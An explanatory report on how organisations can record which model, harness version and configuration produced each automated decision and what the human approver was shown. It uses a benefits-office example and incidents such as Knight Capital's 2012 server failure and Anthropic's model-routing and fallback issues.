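# Recording which model and configuration performed each automated operation, and what the human approver was shown

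## What is recorded when an AI system acts

An operation record is the entry an organisation writes when an automated system decides a case or takes an action. It holds the facts needed to explain that event later: which model produced the output, from which data and under which settings, and, if a person had to approve it, who that person was and what was on their screen. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) list welfare, housing, credit, immigration and employment among the fields where organisations already use automated systems to make decisions about people.

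In an invented example, a benefits office uses software that sends each claimant's file to a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. An outside company (the provider) runs the model on its own computers. The model proposes to continue, change or stop the payment. On 4 March it proposes to stop one claimant's payment because of undeclared earnings. A caseworker reads a summary on her screen and presses "approve", and the payment stops. In November the claimant asks why. The office must now establish which model made the proposal, what data and settings it used, and what the caseworker saw when she approved it.

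The office has a case file with the outcome and the caseworker's name. It also has a deployment log, which lists the software and model versions it released, where and when. One entry records the release of version 3.1 of the casework software to all branches on 24 February. But the claimant is asking about an operation, which is one decision or action by an automated system, such as a refused claim, a trade or a tool call (a model's request that another program do something). To identify the version that performed the operation on 4 March, the office has to assume it was the one released by that date. This assumption can fail in several ways, for instance when two versions run side by side during a gradual release.

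The caseworker is the approver, the person who must consent before the system carries out a proposed action. The approval record is the part of the operation record that covers who she was, what the software showed her and what she did. Brandes (2026) describes the office's problem more generally in *Record Sufficiency*, arguing that organisations usually keep the inputs to a decision and its outcome, but less often keep the step in between, meaning which rule somebody applied, to what material and with what limits.

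### Naming the model

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that it uses to turn an input into an output. The benefits office never handles the weights. It sends the provider a request containing a model name, and the provider decides what that name refers to. A model alias is a name that the provider can point to different versions over time. A model snapshot is a dated or numbered name that, according to the provider, refers to one fixed version. For example, OpenAI has listed the alias "gpt-4o" alongside the snapshot "gpt-4o-2024-08-06".

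An office that recorded only "gpt-4o" for an operation on 4 March would still have to find out which snapshot the alias pointed to that day. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a customer on OpenAI's developer forum asked when "gpt-4o" had begun to point to its August snapshot. The reply listed the snapshot for each alias but not the date each pairing began.

Providers also use the words inconsistently. OpenAI's *Changelog* calls "chat-latest" a snapshot, but the company pointed it at new models on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, so it is an alias by the definition above. Even with a true snapshot, customers have only the provider's promise that the model will stay fixed, because they cannot inspect the weights to check. A forum thread, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes OpenAI's 2023 wording that each pinned model is stable, "meaning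 that we won't make changes that impact the outputs".

The requested model is the one that the office's software named, and the served model is the one that produced the answer. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a document from an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring data, gives each its own field. In its sample values, the requested model is "gpt-4" and the served model is "gpt-4-0613". The two names can also belong to quite different models when a fallback passes the request to a second model because the first declined or failed. According to the document, several companies accept requests in OpenAI's format while running other companies' models, so the server's address may help to identify what answered. The served-model field is better evidence than the requested name, but it still contains only a name that the provider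 reports.

### The configuration around it

Configuration means everything besides the weights that shapes the output. Much of it sits in the harness, the software around a model that assembles its input, runs its tools and handles its output. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) repeats an example from the documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. Researchers have not agreed on one definition. Some use "scaffold" for what developers put together before the model runs and "harness" for the software that then runs it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) drops the distinction because, in practice, the harness keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents as it runs. The broad definition suits record-keeping because the caseworker sees the same bad proposal whichever part is at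 fault.

A harness has its own versions. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) studied five open-source programming harnesses, which averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. In their example session, an update took effect without any action by the user. They ask researchers to report the harness version as well as the model.

The parts of a configuration, each with one way in which it can change an output, are these:

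- Instructions, the standing text that sets the model's task and limits. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line, added in April 2026, that held most final replies to 100 words. Tests of the instructions line by line later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, for two different models.
- Sampling settings, which govern how much chance enters the choice of each next piece of text. At a high "temperature" the same file could yield "stop the payment" on one run and "ask for payslips" on the next. GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI, accepts no custom temperature, and there the record can only note that the provider chose.
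- Reasoning effort, the amount of working-out that the model does before it answers. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report on a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games, the model scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort in the same harness.
- Tools. A model that can query a payroll register may find that the claimant's job ended in January, where a model without the register has only her old claim form. Customers of OpenAI's service for building agents can replace the tool list in the middle of a session, so a list saved at the start may be out of date when the model acts.
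- Retrieved documents, which the software looks up and adds to the input. If the search returns last year's guidance, with a lower earnings limit, the model may propose a stop that this year's guidance rules out.
- Thresholds. Suppose the office proposes a stop whenever a risk score reaches 0.80. A claimant at 0.78 keeps her payment. Lower the threshold to 0.75, and the same score from the same model stops it.
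- Surrounding software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning between moves, and summarised a long history where it had previously cut off the oldest part.

The scores come from puzzle games that take many moves, where memory matters a great deal, and they don't measure how large such effects would be in a benefits case. Still, they are enough to show that a model name alone is an incomplete answer to the claimant.

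The provider's catalogue also separates model from configuration less clearly than the definitions do. In November 2026 OpenAI released healthcare versions of several models, each combining an existing model with a harness for clinical questions under a single new name. In September it had fixed a fault in how its systems encoded images for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna without changing either name. An office that fed photographed payslips to either model could have got different readings before and after the fix, while the model field in its records stayed the same.

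### Three uses of the same record

Cobbe and colleagues argue that what an account must contain depends on who it is owed to. They warn that too much information, or the wrong kind, can hide a decision just as too little can.

The claimant wants an explanation that tells her which earnings figure counted against her, where it came from, which rule the office applied and how to challenge the result (what the law obliges the office to tell her is a separate matter). The harness version is of almost no use to her. Brandes offers a test that fits her case well: a reader with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see what people may and may not rely on it for, derive it again or see why that is impossible, and challenge it. The record must also be true, and checking its format cannot establish that.

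Suppose the office then discovers that the earnings belonged to another person with a similar name. It must investigate the fault and find out how many other claimants the fault affected. This means searching thousands of records, including those of people who never complained, for the same model, harness version and data source. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators of such failures need, including the complete inputs and outputs of the model and its surrounding software, the tools with their versions and errors, and logs of what the developers changed and when. The paper recommends including the exact model and system version in every incident report, partly so that investigators can group incidents that share a cause. A clear letter to one claimant could omit nearly all of this information.

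Assigning responsibility requires facts about people. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) lists three things to record: the person who relied on the output, anyone with the power to reverse that step, and the result. For the benefits office, that means the caseworker's identity and authority, who set the threshold, and who designed her screen. If the screen showed only "income mismatch, high confidence", with no source for the figure, a tribunal might judge her approval differently than if the other person's name had been visible. The paper also says an agent's actions should be recorded by the system that watched it and never by the agent itself, which is sensible wherever the record may count against its author.

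### Reconstruction and reproduction

Reconstructing a decision means knowing which model ran, its input and settings, what it proposed, who approved the proposal, and what screen the approver saw beforehand. Reproducing it means running the operation again and getting the same output. Ezell and colleagues, however, use "reconstruction" for re-running an incident, which is reproduction in the sense used here.

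An office can keep a full record without being able to rerun the model, and vice versa. With the record, it can reconstruct the March decision even if the model no longer exists. Without it, the office might rerun the model in November and get "stop" again, but that would only show what the model does with the current file. The office still would not know what the file contained in March or what the caseworker saw.

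The fields needed to reconstruct an automated operation are fairly uncontroversial. For laboratory software whose next step depends on a model's output, *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) calls for recording the model and its version, the exact input and how the software prepared it, the settings, any estimate of confidence, the decision rule and the resulting action. The benefits office could use this list with little change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that a log should keep a tool's output separate from the model's interpretation of it, because later readers will otherwise mistake the interpretation for fact.

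Some parts of a decision can be recalculated from the record. *Brain API* (2026) describes a control layer that chooses among an agent's possible actions under a set of policies, and tests how many of six questions an auditor could answer from the record of each choice. On average, the auditor could answer all six from the control layer's record and two from an ordinary log of admissions and rejections. One question was whether the decision could be derived again, which the auditor can do from the control layer's record by taking the top-ranked option that passed the policies. The benefits office could likewise recalculate the result of its threshold check, since a recorded score of 0.83 against a recorded limit of 0.80 always gives "stop". Checking the 0.83 itself means running the model again, because the model produced it.

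It may not be possible to repeat an operation. A request can include a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, but OpenTelemetry says only that requests with the same seed are "more likely" to return the same result. Providers also withdraw models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company gave notice on 8 May 2026 that it would shut down "gpt-5.2-chat-latest" on 10 August. An office that used that model in March could not call it in November. A record still passes Brandes's test if it explains why nobody can derive the decision again.

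Reconstruction has to happen before the material is deleted. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both offered approved customers terms under which they stored none. Under either arrangement, the provider would have no copy of the March request by November unless it had a special reason to keep one. Asking the model for its reasons in November would not replace the missing record because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out, that is a different operation, which produces a new text about an old decision. Brandes makes a similar point about people, that a record written later may be accurate but a reader cannot tell it from a rationalisation.

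### What the office needs to find out

The claimant's letter leaves the office with three questions, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

- Why can it not work out from the deployment log which model and configuration handled her case? The evidence is an analysis of how new versions reach users, together with incident reports and tests of hosted models. An incident report can establish that a mismatch happened. It says little about how often, and tests can measure that only for the services and dates they cover.
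- Which fields does an explanation of the decision need? Statutes and judgments set out what organisations owe to the people affected. Sector rules and logging standards turn such duties into fields, and some of them come from industries that had to account for automated actions before language models existed.
- How should it document what the caseworker saw? Experiments on people measure whether a change in the display changes what they approve, and so which features of a screen are worth preserving. Existing record designs offer ways of preserving them.

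## Why a deployment log does not identify the model behind an operation

The benefits office infers which model version made a proposal by finding the last release in its deployment log before the date in the case file. For 4 March, this gives version 3.1. Engineers diagnosing a fault often start the same way, by blaming the most recent installation. *Praxium* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faults in cloud software, describes this approach as naive, and as less reliable when several installations happen close together.

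The inference gives the right answer only if all of these conditions hold:

- Only one version was running at the time.
- The switch from the old version to the new one happened everywhere at once.
- The times of the operation and the release come from clocks that agree, and the operation's time is the moment when the model ran.
- The log lists every change to every component that shaped the output.
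- Each model name in the log refers to one fixed version.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes the problem more generally. It writes r(i; c) for the configuration that a name i leads to in a context c. The context includes the time, the user, the region, the account type, the provider's machines and the request's route. A name is stable over a set of contexts if it leads to the same configuration in all of them. A deployment log lets the office look up a version by time alone, so it identifies the right version only where the other variables make no difference.

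### Two versions at once

In a staged rollout, software teams deliberately run two versions side by side. They send a small share of traffic to the new version, keep the rest on the old one, and compare the two before going further. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's guide to running large online services, explains that this limits the effect of a faulty release. If a new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail. Davidovich and Chamley, in *Canary analysis*, report an estimate by the navigation company Waze that such releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. CloudKitchens uses them for over 80% of its service releases, according to Dauginis and Chen in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*. That is one company's account of itself, but it suggests that overlapping versions are normal practice at some firms.

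Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions a day. It sends 10% of them to a new version for three days, then 50% for two days, and then all of them.

| Stage | Decisions | Made by the new version | Errors if the office credits all to the old version | Errors if it credits all to the new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three days at 10% | 30,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 27,000 |
| Two days at 50% | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
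| Total | 50,000 | 13,000 | 13,000 | 37,000 |

With only the log, the office's best option is to attribute each decision to the version more likely to have made it. When the new version handles 10% of decisions, that is the old version, and at 50% the two are equally likely. The office gets about 13,000 of the 50,000 decisions wrong, or 26%. If the log gives only the first day of the rollout as the release date, the office will attribute every decision to the new version and get 37,000 wrong.

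These errors matter most when the new version turns out to be faulty, because the office then needs to find the 13,000 people whose cases that version decided. If the office attributes all five days of decisions to the old version, it will miss all of them. It can use the log to estimate roughly how many people were affected, but not to identify them.

A deployment log doesn't show which version handled each request, but that information exists during the rollout. Google tells teams to break down their monitoring data by version, because otherwise they cannot compare the new version with the old one. An office whose software does this already has the version for each request and only has to save it.

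Versions can also differ by location. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes how Microsoft's cloud service Azure releases updates to its own infrastructure. After several test stages, an update goes to lightly used regions, then to busier ones, and then to one region in each pair before the other. More than 20% of rollouts took over 1,000 minutes (nearly 17 hours). Azure made more than 300 deployments a day, and about 45% of its clusters (groups of machines) received several in one day. A benefits office will make far fewer, but if it updates its software branch by branch in a similar way, two caseworkers could be using different versions on the same afternoon.

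A log entry for the start of a release does not prove that the release reached every machine. Azure's monitoring system automatically stops a rollout that appears to be causing faults, and staff can miss a server, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

A feature flag, which turns on some behaviour for some users without a new release, causes the same problem within a single version. Version 3.1 could contain both an old and a new set of instructions for the model, with a flag that selects between them by claimant number. The log would correctly give 3.1 for every claimant but not show which instructions the model received. *Safe Velocity* (2019) describes software companies that run several variations of a product at once as experiments and combine these with phased rollouts. Ristea and Mavroudis list selective rollouts, experiments and account-specific rules by model providers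 among the routine reasons why one model name can lead two customers to different configurations. The office would have no log of these provider-side differences.

### Which moment the timestamp records

A case file often records only one time for an operation that has several steps. The office's software puts a claimant's file in a queue, sends a request to the model, receives a proposal and shows it to a caseworker, who may approve it days later. If a new version is released between the request and the approval, looking up the approval time in the deployment log gives the wrong version.

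Queues can put hours between a request and its answer. In July 2025 Google added a batch mode to its Gemini service that accepts many requests together and processes them later. If the office submits 2,000 files at five in the afternoon, releases a new version of its software at eight, and collects the answers the next morning, the new version interprets answers to input that the old version assembled. A retry can also span a release. If a request fails at 11:58, the office releases a new version at noon, and the software resends the request at 12:03, the attempt in the log came before the release, but the answer came from the attempt after it.

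A single case can also pass through both versions. Google points out that in systems that process work in stages, a job often returns to a common pool after each stage, and a different machine may pick it up. It advises keeping each job on machines running one version, because mixing versions makes them harder to compare. Even in ordinary request-and-reply software, the new version may answer a user's first request, and that answer may change the second request, which then goes to the old version. In the benefits office, the new version might summarise a claimant's earnings and the old one might use that summary to propose the stop, so both versions would have handled her case.

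When software uses a cache, the time of an operation may not show which model version produced the result. A cache stores earlier answers so that the software can reuse them to save time or money. Suppose version 3.0 read a payslip on 20 February and the software stored the result. On 4 March, after the office has replaced version 3.0 with version 3.1, the software reuses that result without calling the model. The timestamp and the deployment log are both accurate, but together they suggest that version 3.1 read the payslip, when it was version 3.0.

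Clock error is a smaller problem. Buchholz and Tjaden (2007) sampled more than 8,000 web servers for over six months and found that only about 74% had clocks within ten seconds of standard time. The study is nearly twenty years old and a poor guide to today's servers, but a ten-second error does little harm at a clean switch between versions. If 10,000 decisions are spread evenly over a day, it assigns about one to the wrong version. An error of an hour, which can happen when someone reads local time as standard time, assigns about 400 to the wrong version.

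Inconsistent timestamps and clock errors can make the problem worse. *Let's talk about time* (2021), a guide for investigators, explains that some logs record when a program wrote an entry, while others record when a central server received it. The guide recommends storing times in UTC, the international standard, with local time as an addition. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Incident-response without NTP* distinguishes skew, which is how far a clock is from the official time, from drift, which is the change in that gap. Because clocks drift, measuring a server's clock error in November will not show what it was in March.

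### Model names that change their meaning

The office's log may contain a model alias, which the provider can point to a different model. Google moved "gemini-flash-latest" to Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. An office using that alias would not have released anything on either date, so its log would have no entry for the change. In its list of models, Google promises two weeks' notice by email before such a change. An investigator with the email or the published release notes can work out which model the alias referred to on most days. The notes give the day of the change but not the hour, so operations on 19 May remain ambiguous. Anthropic has given less precise timing for its older models' aliases, which it moves to a new snapshot "typically within a week" of the snapshot's release.

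A model name that looks fixed can later be redirected to a different model. Until 9 March 2026, "gemini-3-pro-preview" referred to Gemini 3 Pro Preview. On that day Google shut the model down and pointed the name at Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. If the benefits office had used this name, Gemini 3 Pro Preview would have made the proposal on 4 March, but anyone who tried the same name a week later would have reached Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Names that include a date can be redirected too. In June 2025 Google redirected "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25" and "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06" to the stable version, "gemini-2.5-pro".

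A reader of the log can also mistake a snapshot for an alias. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias, while "claude-sonnet-4-6", which has the same form, is a snapshot, because the company changed its naming rule between the two. The reader therefore needs the provider's naming rule for that generation of models.

### Answers from a second model

A fallback can change which model answers a request even when the model name is fixed and nobody has released anything. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes this for several Claude models. A safety classifier, a program that screens requests and answers for dangerous content, may decline a request. If the customer has switched on fallback, a second Claude model answers within the same call. In the default mode, Anthropic picks the second model based on the reason for the refusal, and it does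 not publish the routing for each model.

A deployment log cannot be used to predict which requests will go to a fallback model, because that depends on what each request contains. The deployed settings can include the requested model and the instruction to use a fallback, but not which requests needed one. A benefits file should rarely trigger the classifiers, though Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work can. AWS's page *Claude Fable 5.1* warns that the model's refusal rates are "materially higher" than those of earlier Claude models.

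Even a low fallback rate can affect many tasks when each task involves many model calls. Suppose an agent makes 30 calls to work through one claimant's file, and each call has an independent 2% chance of fallback. The chance that the requested model handles all 30 calls is 0.98^30, or about 55%, so about 45% of tasks would involve a second model. Because refusals depend on content, they would probably cluster in certain files, and the same overall rate would then affect fewer tasks.

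After a request falls back, Anthropic keeps the conversation on the fallback model for about an hour. If the 30 calls form one conversation within that hour, the share of tasks affected is still 45%, but the fallback model answers about a quarter of all calls instead of 2%. A single answer can also contain text from both models. If the classifier is triggered partway through a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the first model's partial text. Software that records the model name at the start of such an answer will wrongly attribute all of it to the first model.

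Anthropic's response lists each attempt and the model that made it, so the correct information is easy to obtain. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute, saves the served model for each answer but ignores the fallback setting in batch mode and on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. The same settings in a deployment log can therefore lead to a fallback on one platform and a refusal on another.

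### Changes that never reach the log

The office can log only the changes it knows about, so its log would not show an update Anthropic made to the infrastructure around a model. Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model ID stay the same, but says that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change. It says such an update is the most likely cause when a customer notices different behaviour from a stable ID.

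The office's own staff can cause gaps as well. Suppose that on 2 March the system proposes far too many stops, and an engineer raises the risk threshold from 0.75 to 0.80 directly on the server, intending to file the change later. The log has no entry between 24 February and the next release. A manager who replaces a guidance document in the search index may not log the change either, because they may not think of it as a release. These omissions matter because, in Google's experience, new programs and new configurations trigger most incidents.

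Errors in identifying separate components compound. If the office identified the model, the harness, the instructions and the retrieved guidance behind each decision correctly 95% of the time each, and the errors were independent, it would get all four right in about 81% of cases (0.95⁴). The figure would be 95% if the errors always coincided, because one missed server made all four wrong, and 80% if they never coincided. To get all four right 95% of the time with independent errors, the office would have to identify each component correctly about 98.7% of the time.

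### When the log is enough

The deployment log would be enough for some offices. Suppose this office runs a model on its own computers, keeps the weights file unchanged, and releases the model, harness, instructions, thresholds and guidance together under one version number. It uses a blue/green deployment, which Google describes as running one complete copy of the system for users while another stands ready, then moving the traffic across. Google notes that this requires twice the machinery. The office must also finish its queued jobs before the switch, empty its caches, avoid feature flags, and prevent anyone from changing the servers by hand. Its clocks must agree, and its log must record when the switch finished. An operation eight days after such a switch would then belong to the new version, and a separate version field in the case file would add almost nothing.

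An office that uses a pinned model from a provider can make part of this argument, because it can keep its own software fixed and rely on the provider's promise not to change the weights. But it cannot see the rest of the provider's system, and Ristea and Mavroudis found signs that configurations changed even under model names that include a date.

The decisions most likely to need explaining may fall during a rollout, when the log is ambiguous, because faults tend to appear soon after a change. Li and colleagues report that most catastrophic problems at Azure happened within an hour of a rollout. The ambiguity matters less for routine questions, because rollouts are short. An office with two five-day rollouts a year has only ten days on which two versions of its own software overlap, so a random decision has about a 97% chance of falling outside them.

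A more detailed log helps. Azure's deployment events record the machine, cluster and region, the build version and the time when the update finished. Its system compares faults and updates on each machine, counting a fault as evidence against every component that the machine received beforehand and in favour of any that arrived afterwards. By combining this evidence across many machines, the system identified the rollouts responsible for faults with a precision of 92% to 95%. This is a good result for finding a bad release, but patterns across many faults are much weaker evidence about any one operation. The method also makes mistakes when an effect is slow to appear. In one case, an update deleted a folder without causing any immediate failure, and when a customer's later update needed the folder, the system wrongly identified the later update as the cause.

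The deployment log is still worth keeping alongside a record of each operation, because each can expose mistakes in the other. If a case file gives version 3.1 for a decision on 20 February, four days before the release date in the log, either the file or the log is wrong. On a day when the new version should receive 10% of the traffic, about 10% of the operation records should name it. If none do, the software may be copying the version from an old settings file instead of reading it from the program that ran. The log can also record what changed between 3.0 and 3.1 and who authorised it, so those details don't have to be copied into every claimant's file.

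## Incidents in which the deployed system and the system that acted differed

Several companies and one regulator have published accounts of incidents in which the software or model that did the work was not the one a reader of the release history would expect. The most expensive of these incidents happened in 2012 and did not involve an AI model.

### Knight Capital's missing server

Knight Capital was a brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. Knight wrote new code for SMARS so its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, described what happened next in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted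 the order without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight began installing the code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers, no second technician checked, and nobody at Knight noticed. The eighth server therefore kept Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. On seven servers, an order with that flag went to the new programme as intended, but on the eighth it started Power Peg. Power Peg had once counted the shares traded for each order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counting code elsewhere without retesting Power Peg, so it no longer stopped.

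In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to about 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight Capital's staff looked for the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had received it correctly. This made the problem worse because those servers then began to run Power Peg too. The SEC doesn't give their reason, but they may have blamed the newest release.

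Anyone relying on what Knight believed it had installed would have concluded that all eight servers had the new code that morning. After the attempted repair removed that code from seven of them, the same person would have concluded that only the eighth still had it, although the eighth had never received it.

If Knight had recorded the server, code version and flag for each order, the records from before the repair would have linked all the runaway orders to one server running old code, and the obvious step would have been to disconnect it. The flag alone would not have helped, because the orders that the other seven servers handled correctly also carried it.

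It is less certain that anyone would have looked in time. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC put more weight on missing controls than on missing records, and thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the losses. Investigators later established which code had run on each server, but they had a regulator's powers and Knight owned the servers. A benefits office has no such access to its provider's servers.

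### Requests that went to the wrong servers

Servers can also have the right software but receive the wrong requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that this happened in August and September 2025 and overlapped with two other faults.

On 5 August, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a planned, much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Those servers gave worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic shared work between servers increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

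About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 messages would have about a 30% chance of at least one error. In practice the errors clustered because Anthropic's routing tends to send follow-up messages to the server that handled the first, so some people received several poor answers in a row.

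A customer's deployment log would have correctly named Sonnet 4 throughout. The share of requests that were misrouted also depended on the platform, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic installed a bad setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The setting sometimes gave a high probability to text that should almost never appear, so a Thai word could appear in the middle of an English answer. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The third fault began on 25 or 26 August; Anthropic gives both dates. New code for choosing each next piece of text triggered an old error in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

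A customer who used the first public notice to search for affected operations would have missed some. Willison (2025) quoted that notice on 9 September. It listed Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 as affected from 26 August to 5 September by what appears to be the compiler fault. On 17 September, Anthropic added Opus 3, where it had rolled back the code on 12 September after complaints consistent with the fault. Anthropic also reported that it had never managed to reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4.

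Anthropic's engineers took weeks to match complaints to changes, even though they presumably had the full release history. Complaints began in early August and at first looked like normal variation in feedback. The faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. The company's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's change, because the change looked routine.

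To link a complaint to a cause, the engineers needed to know which server configuration had handled the conversation. A customer cannot record this, because the provider chooses the server and even a correct model name does not identify the configuration. But a customer can keep the identifier that comes with each response, which lets the provider look up the request if it still has a record of it.

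Anthropic did not publish a measurement of how much worse the misrouted answers were. If one of the benefits office's requests had gone to the wrong server, the right server might have produced the same proposal. With a record of the server configuration, the office would at least know which cases to check.

### One model with several configurations

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code again complained of worse answers, but this time the models and their servers were working normally. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the harness. These changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not customers who called the models directly.

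On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long waits had made the program appear frozen. It reversed this change on 7 April. On 26 March it released an update meant to discard old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a fault, the program kept discarding reasoning at every later turn. The model continued working without its reasons for earlier steps, and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic fixed the fault on 10 April. The third change, the limit on reply length described earlier, lasted from 16 to 20 April.

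| Dates in 2026 | Changes in effect | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Medium effort by default | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 26 March–6 April | Medium effort by default, and lost reasoning in some sessions | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 7–9 April | Lost reasoning in some sessions | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 10–15 April | None of the three | |
| 16–19 April | Limits on reply length | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

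A record of only the model would show "Opus 4.6" in every row. Dates alone would not identify the configuration either. Most users kept the medium effort setting, but anyone could change it, so two people working on 20 March might have used different settings. The 10 April fix came in version 2.1.101 of the program, and a copy that had not yet updated would presumably still have had the fault.

Each change left a trace that the harness could have saved. Claude Code sends the effort level to the model with every request, so the value was available even when the user had never chosen one. The full input would have contained the limits on reply length and shown that earlier reasoning was missing.

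The harness version would have been less reliable evidence of the lost reasoning. Anthropic's staff tested public builds but did not see the fault, because an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions. An experiment that ran only inside the company made it even harder to reproduce. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week.

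Little published evidence shows how much these changes mattered. The evidence for the length limits is the 3% drop mentioned earlier. In its own tests of medium effort, Anthropic found "slightly lower intelligence" and much shorter waits on most tasks. It gives no score for the lost reasoning. A benefits office can't use these results to work out how many of its proposals such changes would alter.

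### Test scores that combined two models

Fallback made it harder for outside organisations to test Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how the model's classifiers blocked some test questions and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them. Claude Code switched models automatically and recorded each switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which answers came from Opus 4.8. Testers who called the model directly got a refusal unless they had turned fallback on.

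Vals AI, a company that tests models, published two sets of scores. One included answers from Opus 4.8, and the other counted every refusal as a failure. The overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Opus 4.8 therefore gave about four in ten of the correct answers in the higher GPQA Diamond score, although the heading named a different model. An overall average can look sound even when one kind of case depends heavily on a second model.

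Artificial Analysis, another testing company, saw fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its main index and published only the combined score. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test made of long tasks. It passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% where Opus 4.8 took over. The published rate for all tasks is 22.0%, but with 35% of tasks diverted it would be 21.0%, so the figures probably come from slightly different sets of tasks.

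In these tests the release history was accurate, since the testers had requested Fable 5 and Anthropic had released it, but only the log of each task identified the model that answered. The rates are a poor guide to ordinary office work, because the tests contain many science and security questions of the kind the classifiers look for. The rates could also change, because Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time.

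### Finding the served model in a response

For customers who call its models directly, Anthropic documents three places in a response that identify the model.

| Part of the response | What it contains | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "model", at the top level | The model that produced the returned message | In a streamed answer it arrives first, before any switch partway through |
| "fallback" block | The model that declined, the model that took over and the category of the refusal | Absent when a later turn goes straight to the second model |
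| "usage.iterations" | An entry for every attempt, with its model | In a streamed answer the complete list arrives only at the end |

When an answer is streamed to the customer, the first event, "message_start", includes a model name. If Fable 5 declines before writing anything, Anthropic holds that event back until the second model has started, so the name is correct. If Fable 5 declines halfway through, Anthropic has already sent the event with Fable 5's name, and the second model's name appears only in the fallback block and the closing list of attempts.

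The same request can produce a different text when the customer does not use streaming, because Anthropic leaves out the first model's unfinished text and the second model answers without seeing it. The list of attempts still includes the abandoned one, so the office could tell that it had taken place.

When Anthropic sends later turns of the conversation straight to the second model, no model declines them, so the response has no fallback block. Software that checks only for that block will miss the substitution. The list of attempts still contains a "fallback_message" entry for the second model, but no ordinary entry for the requested model. The requested model's name therefore doesn't appear in the response, and the office has to save it from its own request.

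A "fallback_message" entry does not prove that the second model answered, because the last model to refuse also gets one. Anthropic tells customers to also check why the response ended. Its fallback setting does not carry over to model calls that a tool makes on its own, so an agent's task may include calls with and without fallback. Recording only one model name for the whole task would hide this difference.

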